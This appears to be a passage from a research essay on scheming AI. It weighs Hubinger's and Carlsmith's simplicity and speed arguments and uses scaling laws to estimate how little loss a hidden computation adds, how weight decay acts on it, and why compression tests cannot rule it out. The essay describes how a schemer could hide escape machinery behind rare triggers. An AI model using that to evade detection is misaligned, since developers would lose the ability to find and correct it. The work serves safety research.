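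Hubinger compares a schemer with an aligned model on simplicity and speed, where an algorithm is simple if it takes few bits to specify in the weights. Simplicity favors the schemer, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well during training, so training can settle on one that is easy to specify, whereas an aligned model has to specify what the developers want, which may be complicated. Speed favors the aligned model, because the schemer also has to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later. Hubinger argues that this reasoning takes extra computation but no extra weights, since the model can work out what the developers want from general knowledge it needs anyway.

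Carlsmith thinks deciding to play along is probably easy. Checking for chances to escape human control could take much more reasoning, because developers may set traps that look like opportunities. A schemer may also sabotage its developers' work in the meantime, which takes even more reasoning because it has to avoid getting caught. Carlsmith suspects some of this reasoning needs its own weights, which would make the schemer less simple than Hubinger assumes.

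### Two ways a cost could matter

Carlsmith describes two ways in which simplicity and speed could influence training. In the "contributors to reward" framing, training selects only for reward, which in pre-training means a low loss. A simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters that can lower the loss in some other way, and extra reasoning hurts only by using up steps that could have gone into the task. In the "extra criteria" framing, training favors simple or fast solutions even when they earn no more reward, much as a scientist may prefer a simpler theory that fits the data slightly worse.

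The framing determines what an estimate of the increase in loss can show. If only reward matters, an increase too small for training to respond to has no effect. If training also favors simplicity for its own sake, it could remove a computation that doesn't raise the loss. Weight decay is one such extra criterion, because it penalizes large weights whether or not they affect the loss. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the two framings are different ways of describing the same thing, but Carlsmith was not convinced.

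### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith estimates the advantage in simplicity by asking how many parameters a concept such as honesty takes up. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts this complex, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

A schemer can't save even that much, because it also needs to understand honesty to fake it. It saves only on whatever makes honesty the model's goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. Carlsmith allows one parameter per bit, so the saving is at most about 50 parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it would be about 14.

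To estimate the effect on speed, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten of them, scheming uses 0.1 percent of the computation. Saving 0.0001 percent of the parameters seems unlikely to make up for this, so Carlsmith guesses that the schemer is at a disadvantage overall.

He calls the calculation hazy, and it has clear gaps. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its useful work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. The calculation also covers only a single pass, while many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

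Both effects may also be too small to affect training. According to Carlsmith, the length of the scratchpad developers give a model, or when they stop training, could easily matter more.

Developers could deliberately increase the performance penalty for scheming, for example by giving models less time to reason. Hubinger doubts that this would be competitive, because larger models do better partly by using more computation on simpler algorithms.

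### Doubts about counting and simplicity

The case for expecting schemers often starts with a counting argument. Many goals would lead a model to scheme, but only a few would lead it to do well in training without scheming, so most models that do well are schemers. Carlsmith objects that this argument is weak unless training is about equally likely to pick any of the models that do well. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other suitable goal, and each training step can halve the set of candidates. Then 100 extra steps would cancel the schemers' advantage in numbers, and a large training run has far more steps.

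He gives more weight to a looser version, which he admits is informal. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still do well, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is a good reason to rule it out. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

Simplicity arguments have further problems. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and critics doubt that program length is a good guide to which networks gradient descent finds. Carlsmith also points out that if training selected strongly for simple goals, it should produce models with goals unrelated to their training, such as maximizing the amount of hydrogen. He finds that outcome hard to believe.

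Comparing simplicity and speed is most relevant if training arrives at much the same solution whatever route it takes. If the route affects the solution, even a correct comparison may be irrelevant, and the question is whether each small step toward scheming would improve performance. Hubinger thinks the route would be short, because training only has to turn goals the model already has into long-term ones. Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could make that change in small steps that each raise the reward.

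### The cost in parameters

The "contributors to reward" framing allows a rough estimate of the cost. It uses the usual scaling law for N parameters and D training tokens,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with the constants that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. If a fraction f of the parameters does nothing useful, the network should perform like one with (1 − f)N parameters. For small f, the loss then rises by about

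f · α · A/N^α

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the unrounded 2022 values as A = 406.4 and α = 0.3392. Hoffmann and colleagues used their own results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, A/N^α is 0.085 nats, the most the loss could fall if the model grew without limit. Multiplying this by α and by f = 0.0001 gives 0.0000029 nats per token. The table applies the law to other fractions.

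| Share doing nothing useful | Parameters | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 70,000 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.01% | 7 million | 0.0000029 |
| 1% | 700 million | 0.00029 |
| 10% | 7 billion | 0.0031 |
| 50% | 35 billion | 0.023 |

Seven million parameters provide a lot of room for a hidden computation. At 3.6 bits each, they can store about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. A developer could make up for losing them by training on roughly 100 million more tokens, which is less than 0.01 percent of Chinchilla's training data.

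A hidden computation of fixed size raises the loss more in a smaller model. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 7 million idle parameters would raise the loss by about 0.00005 nats, 18 times as much as in the larger model.

Giving up ten of 10,000 sequential steps, as in Carlsmith's speed estimate, would also raise the loss only slightly. If this is like removing 0.1 percent of the layers, and therefore 0.1 percent of the parameters, the loss rises by about 0.00003 nats.

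### How well the figure holds up

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed most of Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected fit differs mainly in E and in the term for training data, so the predicted increase in loss from having fewer parameters hardly changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fit also hardly depends on how the models' parameters are counted. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit to the Chinchilla data.

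A fit to different models is a better check. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They fitted the usual law and also one from *Skaling* (2026), in which the benefit of more parameters depends on the amount of data:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k at about 0.41, this law was about three times as accurate in predicting the losses of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had been left out of the fit.

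| Fit | Cost of 7 million idle parameters out of 70 billion (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.0000029 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.0000028 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.0000028 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, usual law | 0.0000053 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, *Skaling* law | 0.0000040 |

The first three fits agree closely because they use largely the same data. The last two extrapolate to a model about 70 times larger than any in the fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found alternative fits to four published datasets, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, that matched the results at least as well as the standard fit. Far beyond the data, their estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The true cost could therefore be several times higher or lower than the rough estimate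 in the table.

### Comparison with random variation

Random seeds determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when both varied, the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), runs of a 124-million-parameter model that differed only in a seed had losses more than 0.01 nats apart on average over training.

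A standard deviation of 0.008 nats is about 2,800 times the estimated increase in loss from 7 million idle parameters. To detect that increase by comparing the average losses of models with and without the idle parameters, researchers would need over 60 million training runs of each kind. The losses of large models may vary less, but even a standard deviation a hundred times smaller would be almost 30 times the increase.

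Researchers can measure the computation's effect on loss more precisely if they know what to switch off in a finished model, can switch it off, and compare the loss on the same text both ways. If the difference varies by about 0.1 nats between tokens, measuring its average to within 0.000001 nats takes about 10 billion tokens.

### Where the average misleads

The scaling law describes whole networks designed at different sizes, so it estimates how much loss rises when a network loses average parameters. Particular parameters can matter much more. Godey and colleagues found that narrow output layers limit the performance of small language models, so a computation that occupied part of such a layer could raise loss a lot. Training could also put an unneeded computation where it does little harm. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained transformers for a long time and found that some layers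 consisted mostly of dormant units. Reusing those units would barely raise loss.

Interference can raise the loss more than tying up parameters does. Suppose the noise that a new feature adds to others in superposition raises the loss by 0.01 nats whenever the feature is active. A computation that runs on every token then raises the average loss by 0.01 nats, about 3,500 times the increase from tying up its parameters. If it runs on one token in 10,000, it raises the average loss by 0.000001 nats. Constantly looking for chances to escape could therefore raise a schemer's loss substantially, while reacting only to a rare signal would raise it very little.

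A hidden computation may also need few parameters of its own. Fine-tuning updates of a few hundred bits can change how a model uses its existing abilities, and a schemer could reuse the planning skills and general knowledge it needs for ordinary tasks. The relevant fraction might then be far below 0.01 percent.

### Small gradients over many steps

Random variation between training runs would make the increase in loss hard for researchers to notice, but gradient descent might still respond to it. Suppose a number g scales the unneeded computation from 0 (absent) to 1 (full strength), and the computation raises the loss by 0.0000029g. At each training step, the gradient for g is 0.0000029 plus noise that depends on the batch.

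If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, a single gradient is almost pure noise. But the steady part adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise adds up only in proportion to the square root of that number. The steady part therefore becomes larger than the noise after about (0.001/0.0000029)², or 120,000 steps. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 350,000 steps, which is long enough. With ten times as much noise, the steady part would need 12 million steps to exceed it.

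Even then, the computation might not disappear. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain gradient descent would lower g by only about 0.0001 in 350,000 steps. Most language models are trained with a version of the Adam optimizer, which divides each gradient by its typical size. In this example, Adam would lower g by about 0.1, leaving 90 percent of the computation in place.

Bayesian learning theory predicts a much stronger pressure against unneeded computation, because it uses the total loss over all the data. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, an extra loss of 0.0000029 nats per token adds up to 4 million nats. If we treat the tokens as independent, the theory favors a solution without the unneeded computation even if that solution's learning coefficient λ is up to 145,000 higher. Nobody has shown that ordinary training responds to differences in loss this small.

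The example with g also assumes that weakening the computation lowers the loss immediately. The loss increase predicted by the scaling law instead comes from comparing two fully trained networks. When parameters stop doing something useless, the loss falls only after they learn to do something useful, so at the start there may be no gradient against the useless computation. Training may still destroy it by accident, because updates from ordinary text keep changing the shared weights and nothing corrects the damage to a computation that doesn't lower the loss.

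### What weight decay removes

Weight decay shrinks the weights behind unneeded computation even when their gradient is zero. In its usual form, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηκ at each training step, where η is the learning rate and κ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and κ = 0.1, a weight with zero gradient shrinks by 0.003 percent per step. It halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 5 percent of its original size in 100,000. If a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, its effect depends on their product, which falls to 0.25 percent of its original size in the same 100,000 steps. The shrinking slows when developers lower the learning rate.

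Weight decay shrinks useful weights too, but the gradient restores them. Suppose a unit's strength is w₁w₂, and each unit of strength lowers the loss by b. If weight decay is a penalty of (κ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) added to the loss, the penalty is at least κw₁w₂, with equality when the weights are the same size. Keeping the unit therefore lowers the total loss only if b is greater than κ. Otherwise, the total is lowest when both weights are zero. With Adam, the threshold also depends on the typical size of the gradients.

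How much of a schemer weight decay would remove depends on what the schemer's computation does during training. If a model's machinery for carrying out an escape never affects its output in training, that machinery gets no gradient from the loss, so weight decay should gradually erase the weights used only for escaping. It would leave the general planning skills, because ordinary tasks also use them.

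The reasoning that makes a schemer behave well is harder to remove. If the model does a task properly because it has concluded that this serves its long-term goal, then the reasoning earns reward, and training maintains it. Carlsmith suggests that training might instead keep the conclusion "do well in training" and drop the goal that led to it, which would eliminate the extra reasoning and leave a model that no longer schemes.

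Weight decay might also change a schemer's goal without stopping the scheming. Many goals lead to the same behavior in training, so, as Hubinger notes, the gradient doesn't favor one over another, and only regularization, such as weight decay, still acts on the goal. Carlsmith considers the possibility that the goal would then drift. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme, because behaving as training rewards would not preserve its goal.

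### Having room, filling it and keeping it filled

Evidence about unused capacity mainly helps determine whether a hidden computation would fit in a model. It probably would fit in a large one. Seven million parameters are a ten-thousandth of a model with 70 billion, and the computation may need far fewer. If the scaling law is roughly right, even a model with no spare capacity could fit the computation by increasing its loss by a few millionths of a nat per token.

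Spare capacity alone doesn't cause gradient descent to add computation. A computation could appear because it lowered the loss earlier in training, because it is a side effect of something useful, or because someone deliberately trained it into the model. Hubinger's argument that scheming improves performance would explain why training might produce it, but that argument depends on how training shapes goals, not on how many weights are free. A small model with no spare capacity could also end up scheming if that were the easiest way to perform well.

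A computation that appears may not last, because weight decay shrinks its weights and later training can change the ones it shares with other computations. Researchers have shown that trained models can have hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions. This makes it plausible that a hidden computation could persist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would create such behavior.

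### Why compression can't rule out hidden computation

If researchers compress a network and its loss rises by less than their tolerance ε, a hidden computation that contributes less than ε to the loss might have survived or been destroyed. The loss doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the test can't show whether the original network contained the computation.

A network could contain a great deal of unneeded or hidden computation within the usual loss tolerances. Under the 2022 scaling law, a network with 70 billion parameters could do without 2.4 billion of them before its loss rose by 0.001 nats. At the 0.5 nats that Urdshals and colleagues allow, a network with about 240 million parameters would count as equivalent to it, even though the smaller network would lack almost all of the larger one's rare abilities, hidden or not.

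Even with a smaller tolerance, compression could remove a computation that never affects the output on the test text, because removing it wouldn't change the measured loss. Researchers who then tested the compressed network for bad behavior would learn little about the original, which is usually the one people use.

A very short description can rule out some hidden content. If someone can describe a network in 1,000 bits, it can't contain a hidden table of 10,000 random bits. But descriptions of large language models are far longer. Qiu and colleagues calculated about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models. At that rate, describing a network with 70 billion parameters takes about 70 billion bits, nearly 3,000 times what 7 million parameters can store. A hidden behavior that mostly reuses existing abilities could take up much less than that.
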